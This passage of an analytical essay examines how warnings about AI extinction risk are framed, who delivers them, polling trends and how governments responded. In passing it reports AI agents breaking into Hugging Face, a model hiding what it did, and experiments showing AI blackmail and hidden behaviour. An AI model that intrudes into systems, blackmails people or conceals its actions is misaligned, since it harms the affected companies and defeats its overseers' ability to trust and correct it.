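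The trial measured at least one action directly, because participants could also sign a real petition for AI regulation. More than a quarter did, though signing takes only a moment. The index seems to set the most effective harm at 100 and score the others relative to it. If so, a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of readers acted, and the gap in actual signatures could be much narrower than the gap in scores. The lab's funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk experimental message testing*, describes an experiment with eight groups. If the final trial also had eight, each group had about 430 people. With about a quarter signing, the difference between two groups would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, so the order of neighbouring harms in the ranking may be due to chance.

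Anger was the only emotion that predicted action, and people were more willing to act on harms that were happening now or that affected others they felt responsible for. These are correlations. The researchers assigned the harms at random but couldn't assign anger, and people who sign petitions may be quicker to get angry. The lab had expected anger to matter. Its earlier article in Waging Nonviolence (2025) listed grievance as the most obvious ingredient of a movement.

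The lab has ties to environmental campaigning, which is relevant because environmental harms came first. Its founder worked with the protest group Extinction Rebellion, and its funders include the Climate Emergency Fund. Registering the plans in advance makes it hard to choose a convenient analysis afterwards, but the wording can still affect the results, since a vivid passage about one harm can do better than a dull passage about another.

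Extinction came last in both tests, which used different methods in different countries, and this is the main reason to take the result seriously. The results for what works best were less consistent. Jobs came first in the American test but well behind the environment in the British one, and the Americans had no environmental messages to choose from. Combining the two tests into a single ranking of harms would therefore be a mistake.

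### Should campaigners lead with extinction?

Some campaigners conclude that they should talk about everyday harms, so that concern about those harms builds support for rules on the most powerful systems. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes how climate campaigners tied global warming to problems people could see, such as traffic pollution. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that AI safety could learn from the climate movement, because both deal with "things which are too terrifying to contemplate".

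Protests and petitions provide limited evidence for the same conclusion. In February 2026 about 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI and other companies, which *One year of PauseAI UK* calls the largest protest ever to focus exclusively on the risks of AI. A petition against a single data centre in a small Pennsylvania town attracted more than 1,800 signatures, but marching through London takes much more effort than signing a petition about a building near your home. The march was also not purely about extinction. PauseAI, which wants a halt to the most advanced development, organised it with Pull the Plug, a group concerned with existing harms, and each supplied about half of the marchers. The two camps had often accused each other of missing the point.

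Messages that lead on jobs or data centres can lead people to ask for things that don't limit the training of more capable models. Someone angry about electricity bills will be satisfied if the company builds elsewhere or pays for its own power. Someone worried about redundancy may want retraining or higher taxes on AI companies. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that public pressure over everyday concerns will make AI a bigger political issue and so create demand for measures against larger risks too. That could happen, but neither test checked whether people who sign a petition over jobs would later support a licence for frontier developers.

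Both tests also focus on the typical person, while a campaign may depend on a few very committed people. In a hypothetical example, a message about jobs gets 100 of 1,000 readers to spend a minute signing a petition. A message about extinction gets only five of 1,000 to act, but each volunteers for two hours a week over the next year. The first message produces less than two hours of effort and the second more than 500. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that warnings of mortal danger recruited the existing AI safety community. A message that attracts few signatures can therefore still recruit the people who will organize a campaign.

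The audience also matters. Unlike someone reading a one-line warning on a screen, a lawmaker at a ControlAI briefing on extinction can ask how it would happen and what to do about it.

The evidence favours opening with a harm that the general public recognises if the aim is to get many people to do something easy. It doesn't favour leaving extinction out, since Hoes and Gilardi's results suggest that people can hear about it without losing interest in present harms. A campaigner who wants strict limits on frontier models will also have to explain the main reason for them at some point. A useful experiment would give one group a message about jobs, another a message about extinction and a third both, then offer everyone two petitions, one for help with retraining and one for limits on training new models.

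All of this evidence also predates the break-in at Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation. Those events may have weakened the explanations for why messages about extinction do badly. The danger is less abstract once AI agents have broken into a real company, and less remote when people who build the systems talk about it arriving by the end of the decade. News affected responses in Social Change Lab's trial, where more participants wrote about their anger over children's safety when reports that the chatbot Grok was making nude pictures of real people were at their height.

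Some signs suggest that the later warnings affected behaviour. LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* reports a September 2026 Opinium poll in which almost one in four Britons said that warnings about the threat to humanity had led them to use AI less or stop. Most of them had cut down rather than stopped. Among those aged 18 to 34, the share who had done either was about a third. But people are not very reliable when reporting how much they use a product, and are less reliable about why their use changed. The question also gave them the explanation. Company records would show whether British use fell. Using a chatbot less also puts little pressure on a government. In the same poll, 37% wanted to pause development of the most powerful systems until there were stronger safeguards, and another 18% wanted to stop it, but the poll didn't measure how many of them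 would sign anything. Social Change Lab could find out by repeating its trial with the same texts.

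## Does it matter who gives the warning?

Social Change Lab's trial compared the content of warnings. Campaigners also have to choose who delivers them, and they often choose an eminent scientist or the head of an AI company. In Hovland and Weiss's experiment, students were much readier to accept an article from a source they trusted, which suggests that the choice matters a good deal. In more recent experiments, the messenger has mostly mattered less than the message, though the cleanest ones concern electricity use and student athletes, not extinction.

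### Telling people that experts are worried

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a much less formal survey than the group's polls of researchers. In 2024 about 570 Americans took part in four rounds, 500 of them in the main one. Each person estimated how likely it was that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment. They then read one of 11 arguments, rated how compelling it was on a scale of 1 to 5, and estimated the likelihood again. One argument was a decoy. Participants were told it was a reason to think AI might threaten humanity, but its conclusion was only that AI might contribute substantially to music production.

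The argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising people's estimates, behind even the argument about music. This is a problem for campaigners like García Martínez, who opens her briefings with a list of eminent signatories.

The wording may explain this, because the argument gave 5% as an example of the probability that experts put on extinction, and a reader of the post pointed out that many participants had started higher. The average first estimate was 24% and the median was 11%. Someone who started at 24% and moved a fifth of the way towards the experts' figure would end up at about 20%. That person would count as unpersuaded in the survey, even though they had deferred to the experts. The Center for AI Safety's statement avoids this problem because it gives no probability.

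The ranking is also very uncertain. With 11 arguments and 500 people, each argument had about 45 readers. In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and the rest didn't change them, so for a typical argument about nine readers went up and seven went down. Even across all 500 people, chance would produce a gap of at least five percentage points about one time in 14. The music argument came third for how compelling people found it, perhaps because they were judging whether AI would change music. AI Impacts calls the poll "small and scrappy" and says it did no careful error checking.

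A more striking result concerned counterarguments, not experts. In the first round, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 didn't change theirs. When it removed the counterarguments in later rounds, estimates rose on average. The rounds weren't a randomised comparison, because they involved different people at different times, but a split as lopsided as 21 to 7 would occur by chance only about one time in 80.

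If counterarguments really have this effect, fame has a drawback. A warning from Stephen Hawking reaches far more people than one from an unknown researcher, but it also prompts journalists to ask someone like Andrew Ng for a reply. One reader suggested following each counterargument with a response, which would be closer to how people encounter the subject in a debate.

### Three company heads and a break-in

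Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports two rounds of focus groups, held in late July and mid-August 2026 with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each part of a message. In July, participants heard that they should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run the companies building AI, had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

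For August, Engagious replaced the three names with a simple account of the break-in at Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of it and many were horrified. Engagious reports that catastrophic risks no longer seemed like implausible fearmongering, and that the new script worked with men and women of both ideologies.

The August script differed in other ways too, so the results are only weak evidence that conservatives distrust technology executives and trust facts. It replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which had gone down badly, with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. It also acknowledged that the danger sounded like Hollywood. Either change could have made people more receptive to what followed. Engagious gives no group sizes, and in a focus group one horrified participant can affect the rest. The August groups may also have already been more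 worried about AI.

Even without these problems, the two rounds would compare a person's opinion with an event, so they can't show whether conservatives would have believed a different person. Party loyalty doesn't obviously explain the July result either, since Musk had worked in Donald Trump's administration. Conservatives may have wanted evidence no matter who gave the warning, while liberals were willing to take an executive's word. To separate these explanations, Engagious could randomly assign people to hear the same script with the break-in, the three executives, a retired general, or none of them.

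In July, participants supported six policies, such as government testing of AI systems and a duty on companies to report incidents, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. This finding doesn't depend on comparing the rounds. A campaigner who wants only those policies may not need a messenger who can convince people that AI could cause extinction.

### Changing only the name on the message

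Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, isolated the messenger's effect much better. They randomly divided 2,142 Americans into five groups. Two groups read that AI could cut buildings' energy use, two read that its electricity use could rival that of whole countries, and the fifth read nothing. The two versions of each message had almost identical wording, but one credited the information to scientists and the other to a news article.

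People then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100. The unfavourable text lowered the rating by 28.4 points when it came from a scientist and by 30.4 when it came from the news. The favourable text raised it by 20.4 and 20.7 points. Changing the source therefore made a difference of 2 points or less. The source clearly affected only one outcome, with people who read the favourable text from scientists showing a slightly stronger preference for AI-enabled fridges. Brodeur and colleagues measured more than a dozen outcomes, so chance could easily have produced this. They also cite an earlier study of household heating, in which changing the content made a difference but changing the source's knowledge and trustworthiness did not.

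Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, tested a bigger contrast between sources. They showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about policies such as letting colleges pay student athletes, but told some readers that a human expert had written them. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, reports that the messages shifted people's views by almost 10 points and that labeling made no difference, although most readers believed the labels.

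These results seem to contradict the Yale study, but the gap in readers' trust was much larger between Oppenheimer and *Pravda*. An American in 2025 might trust an unnamed scientist and an unnamed news outlet about equally. News reports on energy use also usually rely on scientists, so readers may have thought both versions came from the same people.

The recent messages also gave readers something to judge besides the source. For example, readers can be alarmed by the claim that AI in every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland, regardless of who makes it. The Center for AI Safety's statement contains no such reasons for alarm, so its persuasiveness depends mostly on who signed it. The messenger may therefore matter more for short warnings about extinction than for these texts, but this is a guess, and the AI Impacts survey is too small and too confounded to test it.

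Mitts and Raviv designed an experiment that varies both the content of a message about AI and who delivers it (*How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, 2024). The messages cover racial bias, automation at work and the social effects of language models, but not human extinction.

For *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) showed almost 6,200 Americans statements by five well-known people without saying who had made them. They ran the survey for the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that supports letting states regulate AI.

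| Whose statement | What it said | Voters who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | Builders of AI must cultivate moral discernment | 60% |
| Senator Josh Hawley | AI works against the working man | 44% |
| Sam Altman | AI will speed up science and improve life enormously | 38% |
| David Sacks | America should cut red tape so its companies win | 35% |
| Marc Andreessen, an investor | AI may be the best thing civilisation has created | 32% |

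The Pope's statement is hard to disagree with, so his lead is weak evidence of his authority. Showing a second group the same statements with the names attached would have measured how much the Pope's name adds to agreement with his. It would also have tested whether Democrats still agree with Hawley's statement once they know it is his.

### Whom people say they trust

Few experiments have tested named messengers, so campaigners often use polls about trust instead. These polls are useful for ruling out messengers, but trusting someone to build AI is quite different from believing that person's warning about it.

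Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, asked representative samples of Americans to rate scientists from 1 to 5 on 13 qualities. In February 2025, AI scientists scored 3.65 for competence, not far below the 3.91 for scientists in general. The gap was much wider for trustworthiness, where AI scientists scored 2.97 and scientists in general scored 3.56.

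AI scientists got their lowest score, 2.33, on unintended consequences, because many people thought AI science was causing them. Walter and colleagues identify this as the main reason for AI scientists' poor ratings. But someone who thinks AI research is having unintended consequences largely agrees with Geoffrey Hinton, and might rate AI scientists poorly as a group while still believing the ones who say the work is dangerous.

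Ratings of AI scientists also differed little by ideology. Liberals rated them 0.28 points higher than conservatives did, while the gap was 0.85 for scientists in general and 1.32 for climate scientists, whom the researchers had asked about in 2023. So at the start of 2025, a scientist who warned about AI faced a much less divided audience than one who warned about the climate. YouGov's polls on extinction suggest that the audience may be more divided now.

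In autumn 2025 the consultancy Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that respondents most trusted AI researchers at universities and international bodies for guidance on AI safety. Researchers at non-profits and independent technology journalists were also well trusted. Executives and engineers at AI companies were trusted most by the respondents who knew least about what AI can already do. Those respondents trusted them about as much as researchers at non-profits.

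One in five people trusted nobody. The share was 30% among those very concerned about AI's long-term impact and 31% among Republican women. A better spokesperson may therefore make little difference to some of the most worried people. People mostly got their information about AI from social media, traditional news and science communicators, not directly from the university researchers they trusted. A professor's warning usually reaches them after an editor or video creator has chosen which part to repeat, much as Katz's opinion leaders passed on what they had heard.

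Government is no safer a choice. The Washington Times (2026) cites Pew figures in which 44% of Americans had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI well, including 54% of Republicans and Republican leaners but only 36% of Democrats and Democratic leaners. The title of Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) indicates that this is a reversal. People seem to trust the government more on AI when their own party holds the White House, so a federal agency that warns about AI may lose one party's supporters and gain the other's after the next election. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that by October, Americans had little confidence in either party to manage AI.

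Americans trust the heads of AI companies even less. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, 45% didn't trust them at all, 29% trusted them "not so much", 21% somewhat and only 3% a lot. People also doubted the companies' openness before the summer's incidents. In an earlier Quinnipiac poll, reported in The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*, 76% thought companies weren't transparent enough about how they use AI.

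Yet the September poll also found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. If 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the company heads and 73% are concerned, at least 47% must distrust the company heads but share a fear that several of them have voiced. Some may be worried because they don't trust the people in charge. That would also explain why 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development.

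### Are company heads' warnings marketing?

People who distrust the executives often say that their warnings are a sales pitch. A company that calls its product powerful enough to end civilisation also implies that it can do routine work such as writing reports. Some of the British lawmakers whom García Martínez briefed suspected that the warnings were a way to sell the product.

Others think the companies want regulation that suits them. Suppose (the figure is invented) that a licence to train advanced models costs $50 million in tests and paperwork. OpenAI could easily pay that, but a new competitor might never start. A company could also welcome a weak national law because it would replace stricter state laws. This is plausible. Toscano and Stone describe how Trump ordered officials to propose a "minimally burdensome" national framework, and how the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz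 quickly sent Congress its own proposal.

But that firm's co-founder, Marc Andreessen, calls AI a moral obligation and denies that it is a risk we should fear. Much of the money spent on winning favourable rules is accompanied by reassurance rather than warnings. Birnbaum (2026), in *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*, reports that Andreessen and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, have put tens of millions of dollars into the midterm elections to support AI-friendly candidates and light regulation. Brockman's spending works against any plan by OpenAI to use its warnings to bring about strict rules that would crush its rivals.

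The spending does fit a more cynical theory, in which a company sounds responsible in public while making sure nothing much happens. The test is whether the company supports specific bills that would cost it money.

Defenders of the company heads reply that the warnings are admissions against interest. Courts sometimes accept second-hand reports of what a person said if the statement was damaging to that person, because people rarely invent things that could lose them money or their freedom. You can distrust a tobacco executive and still believe him when he says that cigarettes kill. If the reply is right, the 74% who distrust AI executives have no reason to dismiss their warnings. Some people do treat the warnings as confessions. One of Toscano and Stone's respondents wrote that "AI was a mistake, and the creators of it have said so themselves."

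The reply works only if a warning hurts whoever gives it, and often it doesn't. Anthropic told investors that its technology might pose an existential risk, then sold its shares for more than it had first proposed. A vague statement that AI in general could be dangerous doesn't single out any company's product or expose anyone to a lawsuit. OpenAI's admission that its own agents had broken into another company was much more damaging and led to a Senate inquiry. Holding back a finished model is an even greater sacrifice, and both actions are better evidence of concern than any number of interviews.

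A marketing motive also matters less when the messenger provides something to check. People can judge a chief executive's estimate of the chance of extinction mostly by how much they trust the chief executive. If the same company publishes transcripts of its model hiding what it did, outsiders can examine them, whatever the company's motive for publishing. This may be part of the reason Engagious's second script did better, since it described an event instead of the opinions of three wealthy men.

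### Messengers who pay a price

People who leave their jobs and then give a warning, as Hinton, Coxon and Robinson did, are harder to accuse of marketing because they no longer work for the company whose product they would be promoting. Some who leave also give up valuable shares.

A warning is stronger evidence of sincerity when the messenger has to give something up to make it, because insincere people are less likely to do so. Suppose (with invented figures throughout) that 60% of company heads who believe AI is very dangerous say so publicly, and that 40% of those who don't believe it say so anyway for the attention. Someone who thought a company head had a 50% chance of being a believer would raise that estimate to only 60% after hearing a warning. Now suppose that 5% of employees who believe in the danger would resign and warn the public, but only 0.1% of those who don't believe in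 it would. Someone who started with the same 50% estimate for an employee would raise it to about 98% after the employee resigned and gave a warning.

But sincere people can be wrong. Frontier developers employ thousands of people, so a few will hold almost any view. If a company has 5,000 employees and 1% of them expect a catastrophe, one of those 50 could resign every month for four years even if the other 99% disagreed with them. Journalists would report each resignation but not the employees who stayed. An anonymous survey of all staff, run by someone outside the company, would be a better guide to what insiders think.

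Some people also risk more than others when they resign to give a warning. Hinton was 75 and could afford to leave. A young researcher with a mortgage risks more, but may also gain a large audience, a book contract or a job at a safety non-profit. People who already suspect a campaign can treat a resignation as part of it, as some of Trump's allies did with Coxon's.

No experiment seems to have compared how people respond to the same warning from a serving chief executive, a former employee who gave up shares, and a university professor. Such an experiment would be cheap to run. For now, campaigners choosing between these messengers rely on the reasoning above and their own impressions.

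### Political opponents who agree

The point of putting Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon on the same stage is that they agree on very little. A measure is harder to dismiss as a trick by the other side when people from opposite parties support it.

Research on party cues gives some support to this. In two survey experiments, Ma and Miles (2025) randomly varied the parties' positions on an imaginary American trade agreement. People supported the agreement less when they learned that their own party opposed it or that the other party supported it. By analogy, a Republican who hears about a ban on superintelligence only from Sanders may like it less than one who doesn't know who supports it. Adding Bannon could remove the impression that the idea belongs to the left, but it could equally put off some Democrats whom Sanders had attracted.

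The analogy isn't exact, because Ma and Miles told people where whole parties stood, whereas Bannon holds no office and Sanders is an independent. The leader of Bannon's own side has also called the warnings a "hoax". Axios (2026) reports a May poll in which 44% of Republicans said their opinion of AI had become more positive in the past year, compared with 35% of Democrats. Axios suggests that Trump's enthusiasm may be reassuring his party, but notes that the difference could also be because Democratic voters are younger and more worried about entry-level jobs.

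Researchers see similar patterns on other questions about AI. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) found that supporters of the Democrats in the United States and the Greens in Germany favoured limits on what AI systems produce more than others did. Its authors think people are taking cues from their parties' leaders, though people may also choose a party whose views they already share. PsyPost's *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* reports that researchers expect voters to fit AI into existing arguments about unions, companies and markets, and to adopt their leaders' views.

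That hadn't fully happened by the summer. In July the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 84% of Republicans, 85% of Democrats and 87% of independents thought AI was at least somewhat risky for society. Yet by September liberals were far more likely than conservatives to worry about AI ending humanity. People may judge everyday risks from what they see at work and at home, but rely on political leaders for something as remote as extinction. "At least somewhat risky" is also a broad category that could hide large differences in how strongly people feel.

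In a survey experiment, Toscano and Stone told each person about a candidate whose party and position on AI were randomly chosen, and asked whether this made them more or less likely to vote for that candidate. Making AI companies liable for harm to children helped candidates of both parties, and it was especially popular when the candidate belonged to the voter's own side. So an alliance like Sanders and Bannon's may do more by giving each side a messenger of its own than by getting either side to listen to the other's. But protecting children from chatbots is an unusually popular cause, and a candidate who wanted to stop the development of superintelligence might be less popular with both sides.

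## Have the warnings changed public concern and government attention?

Toscano and Stone's respondents judged invented candidates. Real warnings compete for attention with new products, layoffs and elections. Any effect they have should show up in polls and official records. Americans became much more uneasy about AI in 2023, but in spring 2026 they were no more worried about extinction than three years earlier. Governments started talking about extinction within months of the 2023 warnings, but have passed few binding laws to prevent it.

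### Polls that repeat the same question

Comparable long-run data on opinions about AI are rare, as the research website Our World in Data points out. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) and Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) each report one useful American series. YouGov (2025) reports parts of two more, including one about extinction.

| Question | Share giving the worried answer |
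|---|---|
| Pew Research Center: more concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 37% (November 2021), 38% (December 2022), 52% (August 2023), 51% (August 2024), 50% (June 2025), 52% (June 2026) |
| Gallup: AI does more harm than good | 40% (2023), 31% (2025), 39% (May 2026) |
| YouGov: very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% (April 2023), 43% (November 2023), 36% (December 2024), 37% (March 2025), 43% (June 2025), 45% (April 2026) |
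| YouGov: AI's effects on society will be negative | 34% (December 2024), 40% (March 2025), 41% (April 2025), 47% (June 2025), 46% (April 2026) |

The largest change is the 14-point rise in Pew's series between December 2022 and August 2023. The 2022 interviews ended less than three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the next round began on July 31, 2023 (Pew Research Center, 2026). By then, OpenAI had released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute had called for a pause, Hinton had given his interview, and the Center for AI Safety had published its statement. The warnings may have contributed to the rise, but Pew asked about AI in daily life, so people could just as easily have been thinking about chatbots writing school essays. The national figure then stayed between 50% and 52% for three years while the warnings continued.

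That stable average hides large shifts in opposite directions. Between 2023 and 2026, the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. The same famous warnings seem unlikely to have alarmed the younger group and reassured the older one. Jobs are a more plausible explanation for the young, 73% of whom now expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 61% two years earlier.

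YouGov's question about the end of the human race is closer to the subject of the warnings. On April 3, 2023, twelve days after the Future of Life Institute's letter, 46% of 20,810 adults were concerned (YouGov, 2023). On November 20, 43% were (YouGov, 2023). Hinton's interview, the Center for AI Safety's statement and the first international summit on AI safety all came between these two polls. If they had caused lasting worry in many more Americans, the share should have risen. The small fall could be chance. The letter and GPT-4 may already have raised concern by April, but there was no earlier poll to compare with.

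Concern then dropped to 36% in late 2024, according to MarketingProfs, and returned to 45% in YouGov's spring poll (2026). The margin of error on that 9-point rise is about 5.5 points, so at least some of it is probably real. Most of the rise came between March and June 2025, when the share expecting AI to be bad for society also rose, from 40% to 47%. People who are becoming more negative about AI in general may be more willing to say they worry about extinction, even without hearing a new argument for worrying. Neither figure changed much between June 2025 and April 2026, although the Future of Life Institute published its call for a ban on superintelligence in that period.

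People also had many other reasons to think worse of AI. About half of American adults now use chatbots, up from a third in 2024, according to another report by Pew Research Center (2026), and some of them will have had bad experiences. The Next Web (2026) reports that Meta and Microsoft cut a combined 23,000 jobs on one day in April 2026 and that both cited their investment in AI. The share of Americans expecting AI to reduce job opportunities had already risen from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, when Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) repeated the question.

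YouGov's series also has weaknesses. It relies on volunteers who sign up to answer surveys. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) leaves out all such polls because they can be badly biased. In one of them, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but only 3% did when Pew asked a randomly recruited panel the same question. Comparing YouGov's polls with each other removes any bias that stays constant, but not the effect of the surrounding questions. In April 2023 the extinction question was the third of three. In spring 2026 it was number 30 in the published results, after a long list of other possible harms that may have put people in a worried mood.

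Concern rose more clearly on one measure in Britain. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) reports a sudden 10-point rise, after six years of tracking, in the share of people who saw AI as a top threat to human survival. The article mentions both ChatGPT and the Center for AI Safety's statement, but the survey can't separate their effects.

None of this covers the events of summer 2026. Pew finished its latest interviews on June 28, about two weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Gallup finished in May. The best sign of a later rise is YouGov's finding that liberals were far more worried about AI ending humanity in September 2026 than in 2023, while conservatives barely changed. Unless moderates became much less worried, the overall share of people who were worried must have risen. That share was still 45% in April, so much of the rise probably came over the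 summer or in September. The small rise in negative views of AI that Reuters/Ipsos found after Jacob Coxon's resignation could be due to chance.

### How wording changes the answer

Several polls from that autumn produced dramatic headlines. A Politico poll of 2,064 adults on September 13–15, reported in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), found that 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would destroy humanity. That figure combines 17% who called it almost certain, 20% who called the risk significant and 26% who called it moderate. Without the last group, it would be 37%. People could also understand "moderate" very differently, for example as a chance of one in three or one in a thousand.

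This 63% and the 73% in Quinnipiac's September poll can't be compared with YouGov's 45% from April to show that fear rose sharply over the summer, because the questions were different. Polls from 2023 show how much wording can change the results. In August 2023, 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans believed AI could someday pose a threat to the existence of the human race, according to WIOD's *Poll* (2023). In YouGov's polls that April and November, fewer than half of adults were concerned that AI would end the human race. Like "potential" in the Yale survey of chief executives, "could someday" covers even a tiny chance. "Concerned" is ambiguous because it can describe how likely people think extinction is or how bad it would be.

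People don't always answer survey questions consistently. When YouGov asked about the possibility that "a technology" would end the human race, 41% were concerned, compared with 45% when the question named AI. Since AI is a technology, at least as many people should worry about technology in general as about AI. The gap is small enough to be chance, but it suggests that naming AI brings to mind a danger that the general word does not.

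Poll results also depend on which answers people can choose. Pew and Gallup both offered a middle answer, such as being equally concerned and excited, and in each poll only 9% gave the positive one. Quinnipiac's March poll asked whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's daily lives, and 34% expected more good while 55% expected more harm. The 55% was 11 points higher than a year earlier, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In an NBC News poll reported in The Washington Times (2026), 34% of voters said AI's benefits outweighed its costs and 57% said the opposite. More people were negative than positive in all four polls, but the positive share was about a tenth when people could choose a middle answer and about a third when they couldn't.

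Fewer people support a pause in AI development when the question mentions the potential benefits of continuing. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute (2025), just under two-thirds of Americans supported an immediate pause until developers could prove that advanced AI was safe. When Politico asked people to choose between pausing to reduce the risks and continuing because advanced AI could bring large benefits, 48% chose to pause and 31% chose to continue. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it, although most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

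Differences between pollsters can also look like trends. In May 2026, 71% of Americans in an Economist/YouGov poll said AI was moving too fast (Tech Newsday, 2026, *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*). In October, the figure in an AP-NORC poll was 64% (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). It seems very unlikely that Americans became less worried about AI during a summer of break-ins and resignations, so the difference probably comes from the polls' methods.

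A fear can appear new because a survey has asked about it for the first time. In April 2026, Chapman University's annual survey of American fears had two AI items in its top ten, with harm to politics third and harm to the economy seventh. The headline of a Greek report by Gazzetta, *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, announced that AI had entered the top ten for the first time, but this was also the first time the researchers had asked specifically about AI.

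### Worried about extinction, voting on something else

The importance people give AI relative to other issues (its salience) has changed less than their concern might suggest. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June 2026, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but didn't rank AI in their top two. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, finds this combination curious.

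Among voters, 27% thought AI would probably kill everyone, and 25% thought so but didn't rank AI among their top two issues. That leaves about 2% who expected extinction and ranked AI in their top two, or about 7% of those who expected extinction. Among all other voters, between 5% and 6% (4 out of 73) ranked AI that high. Voters who expected extinction were therefore hardly more likely to prioritise AI than voters who didn't.

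Many of them may not have meant "likely" very seriously. Others may have seen nothing a politician could do about it, or had more urgent problems. In April 2023, YouGov had already found at least four other possible causes of extinction that worried more Americans than AI did.

The public may well have paid more attention to AI after Coxon resigned. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, said that AI was consistently one of the top issues for voters at home, "if not the top issue". But Foster was campaigning for a new congressional committee on AI, and people who bring up AI with a congressman known for his interest in it are a poor sample of voters.

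The low ranking helps explain why lawmakers can ignore popular demand for AI regulation. In YouGov's spring 2026 poll, 75% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI, including 48% who wanted much more. Few of them seemed likely to base their vote on the issue, so legislators risked little by doing nothing.

### What governments did after the warnings

A speech, letter or bill that refers to a warning is better evidence of its influence than an official act that closely follows the warning, because the act may be unrelated. The table lists eight cases, including one triggered by an incident.

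| Warning | Official act that followed | Text linking them | Rival causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety's statement, May 2023 | European Commission president's speech, September 2023 | She quoted the statement | ChatGPT; work on an EU law since 2021 |
| Letter, interview and statement of spring 2023 | Bletchley summit, November 2023 | Britain's prime minister quoted the statement a week earlier | ChatGPT; Britain's ambition to be a centre for AI |
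| Warnings by Altman and leading researchers, 2023 | Senate hearings, May and July 2023 | Senators referred to extinction | ChatGPT; regret over failing to regulate social media |
| Hinton's and Bengio's support for California's SB 1047, 2024 | Governor's veto, September 2024 | His message agreed on not waiting for a catastrophe | Opposition from AI companies and investors |
| Experiments on blackmail and hidden behaviour by AI models | House hearing, June 2025 | A member cited the experiments | Rivalry with China |
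| None (the Hugging Face break-in) | Kill-switch and audit bills, July 2026 | A sponsor referred to a model that had "gone rogue" | Sponsors' earlier interest in AI |
| Coxon's resignation, September 2026 | Work on a bipartisan Senate bill | Unnamed sources credited the resignation | The break-in; OpenAI's lobbying; the midterms |
| Calls from company heads to slow down, September 2026 | White House accord, September 2026 | No clear link: Trump had dismissed the warnings | The summer's incidents; companies' interest in avoiding stricter law |

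Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the Center for AI Safety's sentence on extinction in her annual address to the European Parliament on September 13, 2023. She also called for an international panel on AI similar to the one on climate change. The warning gave her an argument, but the quotation doesn't show whether she would have proposed the panel without it. The European Union had been working on its AI Act since 2021, mainly to regulate uses such as screening job applicants. Negotiators later added duties for general-purpose models, probably more because of ChatGPT than the warning.

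Britain's summit is the best evidence that the warnings had an effect. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced it on June 7, 2023, eight days after the Center's statement. The statement can't explain all of Britain's interest, because he had already announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced models in April. But the summit's subject suggests that the warnings had some influence. The governments at Bletchley discussed losing control of the most capable models, whereas ChatGPT's popularity alone would more likely have led to a meeting about jobs, copyright or cheating in schools. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed a declaration that mentioned "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but did not commit them to any law. In 2026, ControlAI was still collecting lawmakers' signatures in support of the binding rules that Britain had promised.

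The Senate hearings show how a warning can change as it reaches politicians. On May 16, 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal read out Sam Altman's old remark that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested Altman might have been thinking of jobs. By July 25, when Dario Amodei, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell testified, Blumenthal was talking about autonomous systems out of control and possible human extinction. He said the word he kept hearing from the public was "scary". But he also said he didn't expect a pause, and compared the AI industry to a gold rush.

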